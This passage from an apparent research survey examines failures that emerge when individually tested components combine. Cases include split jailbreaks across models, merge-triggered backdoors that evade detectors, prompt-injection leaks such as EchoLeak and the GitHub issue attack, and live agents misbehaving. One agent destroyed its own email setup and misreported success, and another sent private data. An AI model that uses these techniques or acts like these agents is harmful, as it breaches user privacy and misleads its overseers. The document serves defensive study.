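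Hagag and colleagues suggest that splitting up a task hides its purpose, since a specialist may see only an instruction to click a button. That is plausible for the specialists, but it can't fully explain the browser results, because the orchestrator received the entire harmful request and most of the change occurred during planning. At that stage, the single agent refused 75% of requests, an orchestrator with two specialists refused 40%, and one with a single executor refused 94%. Refusals during execution were rare in all three cases.

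A tester could therefore have found much of this problem in isolation by giving the orchestrator its real instructions and fake specialists, then counting how often it refused. Testing GPT-4o as a single agent and assuming it would refuse just as often when acting as an orchestrator would have missed the problem. The single agent also differs from the team's agents in its role, instructions and tools, so comparing it with the team doesn't show the effect of the connections alone.

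The model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. With two specialists, harmful completions on the browser rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, never exceeded 3% on the browser however the roles were divided, and completed no harmful coding tasks. Even strong models became more vulnerable on the desktop under simple delegation, so better training had not removed the effect everywhere. But GPT-5.4's results suggest that Zhang and colleagues' failure rates for Qwen3-32B may not hold for current models.

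### Private facts spread across several agents

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal private information when someone combines them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes such leaks as the outcome most specific to agents and least addressed by controls on single steps. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how readily agents allow them.

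The researchers wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold part of the information needed to infer a fact. For example, one agent knows the name behind each customer number, another knows what each customer number bought, and a third has insurance claims. A questioner who combines their answers can infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. Each scenario had a sensitive version and a harmless version, in which combining the answers revealed nothing private. The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of which agents to query and what to request. The results therefore approximate the worst case for privacy with a questioner of that ability.

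By design, no agent had enough information to leak the fact alone, and the experiment measures how often the agents allowed their information to be combined. It gives no evidence that the leak is undetectable from separate records. Anyone who compared the agents' tables could see which columns link them, just as a neighbour could identify patients by comparing two hospital releases.

When the only defence was an instruction to reason step by step, the questioner failed to obtain the sensitive fact in 31.1% of scenarios with answering agents that ran on Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. Patil and colleagues call these blocking rates, but the figures include every failure by the questioner, whatever the cause. With Qwen3-32B and Gemini, the questioner failed just as often on the harmless questions, so those two models showed no sign of protecting the private facts.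 GPT-5 protected them to some extent, since the questioner failed on only 36.4% of harmless questions.

Patil and colleagues then let the agents share their records of the questioner's requests and vote on each new one. A single objection was enough to block an answer. The questioner now failed on 86.5% to 89.9% of sensitive questions, depending on the model, and still succeeded on 66.3% to 70.2% of harmless ones.

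In another defence, each agent knew which combinations of information were sensitive and considered what the questioner might be trying to infer, but couldn't see the other agents' records. This blocked between 88.8% and 96.6% of sensitive questions, more than sharing records did, but success on harmless questions fell to between 52.9% and 61.6%. An agent that can't see what the others have disclosed has to guess whether its own answer would complete a sensitive combination. Guessing cautiously can prevent most leaks, but the agent then also refuses many people who have a legitimate reason to ask.

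## Experiments with components built to look safe alone

Most of the components in the experiments so far were ordinary. An adversary can instead choose or alter components so that they pass isolated tests. Experiments on such attacks show how little sign of danger an adversary can leave in each component, but they can't show how often ordinary components fail together.

### Dividing a task between a safe model and an unsafe one

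The simplest method doesn't alter the models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a person with access to two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them but can't carry out the difficult ones. The person gives the difficult but harmless part of a task to the capable model and the easy but harmful part to the weaker one.

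In one experiment, models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, succeeded in none of the 300 cases. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 2%. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, they succeeded in 43%. Llama succeeded in only 3% when it did both steps itself, so the improvement came from adding Claude.

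Other pairs gave less clear results. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, so the pairing in large part amplified a failure that was visible when Mistral 7B was tested alone. Mixtral, a larger model from the same company, succeeded in 25% alone and did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the programs and Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

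These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and would be different for current ones. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because four of the five weak models did best when paired with the strongest Claude model. Better refusals don't directly address the problem, since the capable model never receives a harmful request. GPT-5.4 had a clean record on harmful coding tasks in Hagag and colleagues' later experiments, but the planning model there saw the whole request, so the result doesn't show whether newer models have solved the problem.

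Isolated tests can reveal both parts of this vulnerability by showing that one model solves hard programming problems and that the other will insert flaws when asked. In Spera's terms, the skill and the willingness are two capabilities that together yield a forbidden third. However, pass/fail results on the whole task would reveal neither capability.

This system is hard to test because only the user assembles it, and the weak model may be released long after the capable one has passed its tests. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is available.

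### Dividing a harmful change between two models

Other attacks split up a change to the models themselves. A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can *merge* several models built from the same base model by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. Merging requires no further training and produces one model with some of the skills of each. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 160 merged models derived from one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

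An adversary who publishes two models can split a harmful change between them so that each share looks harmless, but the shares add up to the full change when someone merges the models. Cryptographers split secret numbers in a similar way. They can share the number 42 between two people by giving one 917 and the other −875, so that neither can work out the secret without adding the other's number. A model is harder to disguise than a number because a model that contains its share of the change must also do its advertised job and refuse harmful requests.

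*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether merging models that are harmless alone could create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers already knew that one bad model can spoil a merged one. The paper's method, MergeBackdoor, worked on an image classifier, a text classifier and two language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The tests used 12 datasets, including traffic signs and film reviews.

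The attack's success rate was no better than random guessing before the models were merged and close to 100% afterwards. Wang and colleagues also report that even the best-informed detectors did not find the anomalies in the separate models.

However, a classifier guessing randomly among ten categories would select the attacker's category 10% of the time, and a rate of 11% might still count as chance. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues state the claim about detectors more cautiously, writing that existing methods fail to identify the anomalies "effectively". Chen and colleagues point out that the attack also requires control of every model in the merge. It mainly produces wrong classifications or fixed outputs.

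### What the tests of TrojanMerge registered

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called TrojanMerge, which splits a change between language models so that the merged model stops refusing harmful requests, even without a trigger. They altered a chat model and a second instruction-following model in each of three model families, and tested them with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

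| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, altered | MMLU score, original | MMLU score, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, chat | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama 2, second model | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 2, merged | 1.9% | 71.9% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3, chat | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3, second model | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
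| Llama 3, merged | 3.1% | 81.0% | 65.2% | 58.2% |
| Mistral, chat | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral, second model | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| Mistral, merged | 24.0% | 85.4% | 61.2% | 53.1% |

The merged models answered some harmful requests that neither altered model answered alone. The two altered Llama 2 models answered 26.3% and 29.0% of the harmful requests, so together they covered at most 55.3%. Their merged version answered 71.9%, so at least 16.6% of the requests were answered only by the merged model. The same calculation gives at least 54.6% for Llama 3 and 36.1% for Mistral. Merging the original models did not produce this effect, so merging alone does not explain it.

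An ordinary isolated safety test detected the attack in three of the six altered models. Among these, the Llama 2 chat model went from about 16 harmful answers in 520 to about 137, and the Llama 3 chat model from about 5 to about 121. In the two Mistral models and the second Llama 3 model, the changes are small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues describe the altered models' rates as "consistently low and comparable to their original counterparts", which is fair only for those last three.

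Even the three models whose safety scores barely changed lost general knowledge. The second Llama 3 model dropped 5 points on MMLU, and the Mistral models dropped 14 and 16. All six altered models also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Their *perplexity*, the usual measure of prediction error, rose by between 6% and 17%. So none of the six would have matched its original in a comparison of both safety and general ability.

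But a tester needs the original model to make that comparison. A platform that accepted any model with fewer than 30% harmful answers would have passed all six altered models. The altered Llama 3 chat model gave fewer harmful answers than the unaltered Mistral chat model, so its score alone would not have looked suspicious. If an adversary presented an altered model as a new one trained for a speciality, a tester might also attribute the lower knowledge score to poor training.

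Where an experiment did not specify the merge settings, Li and colleagues chose the ones that produced the most harmful answers, so the merged models' rates are close to the worst case. With the combined change applied at only 40% strength, the merged Llama 3 model answered 20% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than its altered chat model answered alone. The attack worked best when both models had similar weight in the merge. When one of the Mistral models contributed 90%, the rate fell from about 85% to 47%.

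### Adapters that need a particular partner

People also combine adapters by loading several onto the same model. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that adapters that appear harmless separately can together make a language model comply with harmful requests, again without a trigger. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, gives the example of one adapter for changing a text's style and another for mathematics. With either adapter alone, the model does the advertised task and refuses harmful requests, but with both loaded, it answers them.

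The attack worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. According to Promptfoo, the systems at risk include platforms that rely on checking adapters one at a time with tools such as PEFTGuard and SafeLoRA. Ding reports that the separate adapters "remain benign in isolation", but a tester could say the same of an adapter that slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. TrojanMerge also describes its models as safe in its summary, although the rate of harmful answers had risen by more than 20 percentage points for some of them.

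*LoRango* (2026) reports separate rates for a similar attack on image generators. Two altered adapters each do something useful, such as adding a style, but together they change the picture in a way the user didn't ask for. Each rate in the table comes from 3,000 images.

| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either unaltered adapter alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First altered adapter alone | 3.8% | 2.8% |
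| Second altered adapter alone | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Both altered adapters | 97.9% | 98.7% |

When the component was tested alone, the unwanted change appeared in 2.8% of images. At that rate, a tester who generated 100 images would have a 94% chance of seeing it at least once, but might not recognise it. The language model that judged the images checked for a specific change, but a tester who didn't know what to look for might take one odd picture in 36 for an ordinary mistake by the image generator.

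Testing an adapter with other partners would not help much either. In an experiment with four matched pairs, combining adapters from different pairs triggered the hidden behaviour in only 0.5% of cases. The tester would therefore need a stand-in that closely imitates the missing adapter, but has no way of knowing how to build one.

### How close the isolated signal comes to zero

The attack that comes closest to leaving no sign, which Chen and colleagues call SMOKE, alters only one model. The adversary publishes the altered model as a safety specialist, and someone else merges it with ordinary models the adversary has never seen. The merged model then answers harmful requests that contain a secret trigger phrase.

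The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5 on 120 harmful requests. Alone, the altered models refused every request, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two ordinary models, they answered 86% to 96% of requests that contained the trigger. Merges without an altered model answered at most 7%. These figures count any response without a typical refusal phrase as an answer. When GPT-5.4 judged the responses and counted only those with harmful content, the rates were 72% to 86% for the merged models and still zero for the altered models alone.

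Each model gave no harmful answers to 120 requests, but its true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (the 95% upper limit). The altered Llama model also gave none on two other sets of requests. A tester comparing it with the original would have thought the altered model safer and preferred it, because the original had answered 8% of the 120 requests without the trigger and 10% with it.

Two backdoor detectors also found nothing in the separate models. The first, BEAT, tries to distinguish requests that contain a trigger from those that don't. It scored between 50% and 57% on the altered models, where 50% is chance, and between 94% and 100% after merging. The second, ConfGuard, looks for unusually confident responses and detected triggered requests only after merging. Both methods depend on the model responding differently when the trigger is present, and before merging the altered models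 refused either way.

Other isolated tests did show a difference. The altered Llama model scored 60% on a coding test and 50% on a multilingual one, compared with 69% and 57% for the original. These losses are noticeable, but they don't indicate a backdoor, because developers often accept some loss of ability in return for better safety, and a buyer of a model specialized in safety might expect it.

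Because SMOKE works with many partners, a tester could merge the suspect model with any ordinary model from the same family and test the result. But the tester would probably also need the trigger. Without it, the merged Qwen models refused every request in the main experiments, just as the altered model did alone. The merged Llama models answered 8% to 18% of requests without the trigger, compared with about 3% for merges of unaltered models, so the test might have raised suspicion with Llama.

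In principle, an adversary could make the behavioural signal exactly zero, because merging combines the models' weights and not their inputs and outputs. A tiny network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why. It multiplies its input $x$ by both:

$$\text{output} = a \times b \times x.$$

The output is always $x$ whether both weights are 1 or both are −1, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two networks. Averaging the network whose weights are 1 with a copy of itself changes nothing, but averaging it with the other network makes both weights zero, and the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

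So even the complete behaviour of two models does not determine how the merged model will behave. Unlike the valve controllers' hidden bit, the missing information is available in the weights, and anyone who has both models can calculate the merged one exactly.

Nobody has yet shown a working attack on a language model whose components look entirely normal when tested alone. SMOKE produced no harmful answers in the tests, but its Llama version scored lower on coding and languages. TrojanMerge left every model with more harmful answers or less general knowledge, and usually both. A tester who examines one model at a time may therefore notice a change, but can't tell from a lower coding score what a merge would do. To find out, the tester has to merge the models and run the result, which is impractical for every possible combination on a large platform.

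## Failures of deployed systems whose parts had passed their tests

Experiments show that some failures can occur only when parts interact, but they don show how often this happens in systems people rely on. Records of real failures might show that. Investigators can rarely run a relation-removal comparison after a failure, because a rocket may have exploded or a vendor may have already changed the software. But they can ask in each case whether an isolated test with the right input, hostile if necessary, would have exposed a fault in a single part.

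If a component would have failed on its own under the same conditions, the cause was a fault in that component that no test had triggered. If not, one part may have relied on a false assumption about another, or every part may have done what its makers and users wanted, with no part at fault.

### Telephone features that undo each other

Computer-controlled switches made optional telephone features possible in the 1960s. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues write in *Feature interaction* (2003) that different developers usually add these features at different times and test each one in isolation or with one particular service. Once installed, the features can change each other's behaviour, which engineers call *feature interaction*.

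Call waiting and call forwarding when busy both respond to a second call that arrives while the subscriber is talking. Call waiting plays a tone so that the subscriber can switch to the new caller, while call forwarding when busy sends the new caller to another number. Each feature passes its test when installed alone. But if a subscriber has both, one of them fails, because the network can't keep the new caller waiting and also send the caller to another number.

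No input would reveal a fault in either feature alone, because each handles the second call as it should. Comparing the two specifications, however, shows that they require different responses to the same event. The pass/fail verdicts don't show this conflict, but a record of how each feature handled a second call would. A priority rule can settle which feature acts, but Zave (1999) points out in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that the other feature then doesn't behave as described.

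The conflict is harder to find when the features belong to different people. Suppose Alice has a screening feature that stops calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, she reaches Carol. The screening feature checks the number Alice dials, which works only if the call goes to that number, and Bob's forwarding sends it elsewhere. Calder and colleagues note that such interactions are very difficult to detect, partly because the features may become active at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

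In one of Zave's examples, Bob exchanges emails with Alice through a remailer, a service that gives him an anonymous address and forwards her messages to his real one. He goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message, and the automatic reply goes directly to her from Bob's real address, revealing it. Both services worked as intended, although one could also blame the remailer for forwarding the message with Alice's address as the sender.

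Interactions between telephone features are common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features. Twenty of the 28 possible pairs had documented interactions, 37 in all. This is one of the few counts with a clear denominator, but it isn't a failure rate, because it includes interactions that engineers had already found and written rules for. Some interactions are also useful, such as when a personal directory replaces an incoming caller's number with the caller's name.

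Telephony is probably an extreme case, because all the features modify the same basic service and must share the telephone's few signals. Griffeth lists four meanings for a brief press of the hook, depending on which features are active. The prompts, memory and skills in an agent harness similarly all modify the behaviour of one model.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry board's explanation. The rocket had two inertial reference units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

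Part of the software in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit aligned the unit before launch and continued to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, running it after lift-off allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. This had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. During the flight, the alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

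The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

The board found that testing the navigation unit in isolation would have exposed the problem, although the loss looks like an interaction failure because a unit that worked in one rocket destroyed another. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight of Ariane 5. The unit would have stopped working half a minute after simulated lift-off, which is a failure whatever it is connected to. The main computer's misreading of the diagnostic data was a mismatch between parts, but it did not decide the outcome, because by then neither navigation unit could provide guidance and the board considered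 the loss inevitable.

Ariane 5 was therefore lost to a component fault that testing with the rocket's own trajectory would have revealed. That test was not run because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The developers had found seven variables that might cause a conversion error but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or large safety margins would keep the values in range. That was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4. In Rosenblum's terms, the unit's tests were adequate for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

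The system tests also missed the fault, which was in the inertial units. Engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected, but replaced both inertial units with software stand-ins. They had originally planned to include the real units but changed the plan in 1992. The board concluded that including them could have revealed the failure.

### How many conditions a failure needs

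Individual disasters reveal little about typical failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) instead analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a NASA scientific data system. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

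They compared the results with earlier studies of recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the figures for these and for network security products. The table shows the cumulative share of failures.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | NASA system | Web server | Web browser | Network security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
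| One | 66% | 68% | 42% | 29% | 17% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 93% | 70% | 76% | 62% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 98% | 89% | 95% | 87% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Five or fewer | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Six or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the NASA system, 68% of failures needed one condition, 25% needed two, 5% needed three and 2% needed four. Among 3,045 publicly reported vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three.

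The number of conditions that trigger a failure doesn't determine whether it is a component fault or an interaction between components. A condition is a value of some variable, and several variables may belong to the same component. A single routine might fail only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, and its developer could find that fault by testing the routine alone. One condition can also trigger a failure that needs two components. In another of Zave's examples, Alice's office phone forwards calls to a mobility service, which forwards them to wherever she is. When she is in her office, calls loop between the two.

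Widespread damage doesn't necessarily mean that a failure arose from an interaction between components, either. Kuhn and colleagues mention the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero. The error crashed the local network and disabled the ship, but it began as an ordinary component fault.

These studies don't give the share of failures that arise only from interactions. They do suggest that when a failure requires several conditions to coincide, the number of conditions is usually small, which is the basis for tests that systematically cover small combinations of values. The evidence is weaker for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. Also, only 109 of the 342 medical recall records contained enough information to count the conditions, and failures with complicated causes may have been harder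 to describe fully.

The counts probably also depend on how much the systems had already been tested. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that as developers remove the easy failures, those that remain need more conditions. The network security products fit this explanation, since they were already in use and only 17% of their failures needed a single condition. But the medical devices were also in use, and 66% of their failures needed only one.

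### EchoLeak

Some recent cases involve AI agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, documents and chats and giving them to a language model. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the research group Aim Labs reports that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee an email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The attack relied on *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it should only be reading.

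Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the official severity rating as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

Copilot had several defences, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists how the attack got past each one. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions let the email through. A filter that removed links to outside sites missed some ways of writing a link. A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams proxy, a service that fetches content from elsewhere on request.

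Isolated tests could have exposed some of these weaknesses. Testing the filter with every way of writing a link would have shown that it missed some, which is a component fault. Testing the classifier with a suitably worded email would also have shown a miss, although no such classifier catches everything. The Teams proxy is different because fetching outside content was its job. The browser policy assumed that an approved address was a safe destination, and the proxy made that false.

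EchoLeak thus involved both component faults and a violated assumption. The version that needed no click was also a failure of the combination, because it depended on several weaknesses. With fewer of them, the researchers could still get data out, but only if the employee clicked a link. An isolated test can therefore help prevent a violation that no single part can produce. A tester who examined the filter would have seen a link that it should have removed, but no data leak. Whether anyone fixed the fault would have depended on how seriously they took a broken rule that had done no visible harm.

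### Tool servers

An agent can use tool servers to work with outside services and files. Anthropic's official Git server lets agents use Git, a system that records changes to code. The security company Cyata found three flaws in the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the vulnerability record for one of them, describes a tool that created code repositories and accepted any location on the computer unchecked.

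An attacker who could influence the agent's input could use the Git server alone to delete files and make the model read files it should not see. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that the attacker could also run code if the user had installed a server that gave the agent access to the file system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Anthropic accepted the reports in September 2025 and released fixes in December. It removed the tool that created repositories.

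Testing the Git server alone would have exposed its fault if the tester had asked it to create a repository somewhere it shouldn't. The second server made the consequences worse because its normal functions included writing files, so an assessor who considered only the Git server might have underestimated the danger. INCIBE's record rates the flaw as medium severity, and its description doesn't mention the other server.

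Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, found that an agent using GitHub's tool server can leak private data, a failure that is harder to attribute to one component. A developer gives an agent access to both public and private code repositories on GitHub and asks it to look at the issues (bug reports and requests) in a public one. Anyone can post an issue there, and one contains hostile instructions. The agent follows them, reads private data, and publishes it in a proposed change to the public repository.

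The researchers described this as an architectural problem rather than a flaw in the server's code, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. The server returned issues, read files and published changes at the request of an agent that had permission for each action, so no test of the server alone would have found a fault. Developers could avoid the leak by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

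However, a tester could have given the agent a hostile issue and a fake GitHub server, and would probably have seen it try to publish private data. If the model's specification forbids following instructions in the material it reads, that attempt is a component fault, though such a specification is hard to meet. Willison (2025), commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, and warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. If designers must expect a model to sometimes obey hostile text, the GitHub leak is better described as a failure with no part at fault, because each permission was reasonable alone and the danger came from granting them together.

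Some cases are described too vaguely to classify. Davila, who leads product security at GitLab, reports that her team found two critical flaws in the company's AI agent platform that let an attacker run code, one of them after the platform's general release. Neither involved prompt injection, and both were in the "plumbing" that connects the agents and tools. Testing in isolation might still have found them, because code that passes data between agents is itself a component that someone can test with malformed data.

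### Sorting the cases

| Case | Would an isolated test have exposed a faulty part? | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call waiting and forwarding when busy | No | No part at fault |
| Call screening and forwarding | No | Violated assumption |
| Remailer and automatic reply | No, unless the remailer had to hide the sender's address | No part at fault |
| Ariane 5 | Yes, with the new rocket's trajectory | Component fault |
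| EchoLeak | Yes for the link filter, no for the Teams proxy | Component fault and violated assumption |
| Git and file system servers | Yes, with a forbidden location | Component fault with worse effects in combination |
| GitHub leak | Only if the model had to ignore instructions in what it read | No part at fault |

Whether a failure counts as a component fault or an interaction fault often depends on what the specification requires. Once the designers of a remailer know about automatic replies, they can require it to replace the sender's address before forwarding a message. A remailer that doesn't do this then has a component fault that an isolated test can find, although its behaviour hasn't changed. The Ariane inquiry board recommended the same kind of remedy when it asked for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Isolated tests can therefore guard against an interaction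 only after someone has discovered it.

Better specifications of individual components can't resolve every conflict between them. For example, improving the specification of call waiting alone can't settle what should happen when the subscriber also has call forwarding. Someone has to decide which of the two features takes priority.

### Security flaws in patches that pass their tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied passed tests more systematically, using code that AI agents wrote. They gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some tasks were to write a secure version of insecure code, and others were to repair a known vulnerability in a real project.

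Of 1,050 planned runs, 1,030 produced valid output. The researchers looked for *silent failures*, patches that ran correctly and passed the available functional tests but were insecure. Automated security checks flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170 of them. The agent had left out a necessary protection in 82 of the confirmed cases, introduced a new vulnerability in 52, and added a protection that was too weak in 36.

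In one case, an agent had to repair a program that passed outside input to the operating system as a command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. Testing the program alone with a single hostile input would have exposed the flaw.

The same is probably true of most of the 170 failures, since the researchers found them by examining the patches. The clearest exceptions are nine cases in which the code's security depended on how someone would deploy it, for example because it trusted input from another program. These resemble cases of violated assumptions. Their low number doesn't show that interaction failures are rare, because the checks looked for suspicious patterns in each patch and would miss a patch that was harmful only in combination with a particular component.

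Interaction between agents did contribute to some failures. The four frameworks that divided the work among several agents produced 115 of the silent failures, or about 29 each, while the three single-agent frameworks produced 55, or about 18 each. In one multi-agent run, a planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could request, a second agent wrote code to the incomplete plan, and a reviewing agent approved the code after checking only that it worked. The failure began with an ordinary omission that a tester who read the plan could have noticed. Some multi-agent frameworks also produced additional files, such as build scripts, which created more places for flaws.

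The 170 failures are 16.5% of the valid runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen or had too few examples of. They also reviewed only the patches that the automated checks had flagged, so they may have missed failures in the rest. Current models may also behave very differently from GPT-4o-mini.

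### Why incidents give no rate

Failures of deployed systems are a biased sample. When an isolated test catches a fault before release, the developer fixes it and no incident follows. A collection of incidents therefore overrepresents faults that the tests missed, and can make component testing look less effective than it is.

Which AI cases are known also depends on who looked for them. Security researchers found and demonstrated EchoLeak, the Git server flaws and the GitHub leak before anyone reported an attack. Invariant Labs found the GitHub leak with its own tool for detecting dangerous sequences of actions, and Aim Labs developed a product to block attacks like EchoLeak. The findings are still real, but companies tend to find and publicise the problems that their products address.

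Vulnerability records may have the opposite bias. They usually list a product, the affected versions and a fix, which suits a fault in one component, such as the one in the Git server. A leak that arises from a combination of permissions that are each reasonable has no obvious product to list, so it may never get a record.

Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people installed the Git and file system servers together, or how many other pairs of servers are safe, and nobody has published either number. The NASA error reports come closest to the data needed, because they cover one system and include failures found before release. But Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions behind each failure, not the components. Someone could estimate the interaction-only share, at least for that system, by checking whether each failure in such reports could occur in one component alone.

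## Testing the assembled system: what it finds and what it misses

Developers can look for interaction failures before an incident by testing the real components together. Each component then receives what the others actually send, so testers don't have to guess at those inputs and simulate them with stand-ins. Testers also get a record of what all the components did in the same run, which would reveal the fault in the two valve controllers. But the tests still cover only some of the system's possible behaviour.

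### How a system-level test works

Testers usually assemble the system in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment where its actions have no outside effects. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandboxed simulation that includes the agents with their real prompts, tools and memory; the channels and databases they share; the controls on them; and surroundings that change in response to their actions. Testers then let the agents interact for many rounds, because an agent's behavior depends on the messages and events it has accumulated.

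Some failures take days to develop. In their 2026 report on agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A test of o3 alone could have revealed the invention, but a short test of the group might have ended before anyone saw how long the agents would keep searching because of the file.

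*Red-teaming* means testing a system by attacking it. For a language model, testers usually look for prompts that produce harmful text. For an agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they look for sequences of inputs that produce a harmful action, possibly across several tools, agents and sessions. They may send malformed requests to the tools or try to exceed the limits on an agent's authority. They may also plant something, such as a false record in memory, then trigger it later and trace how far the effects spread.

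Faults can also occur without an attacker. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend making an agent unavailable, delaying its responses or having two tools contradict each other, and then measuring whether the system stops the fault from spreading or amplifies it.

### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited AI researchers to try to break six agents, and twenty took part over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, had email, persistent memory and permission to run system commands, and could chat with people and other agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

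In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to another person's agent, Ash, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept asking, and Ash eventually wiped its own email setup and reported that the password was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. A tester who read only Ash's final message would have recorded a success, so system-level tests need to check files, accounts and other lasting changes.

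Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number that an email contained. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank account and medical details.

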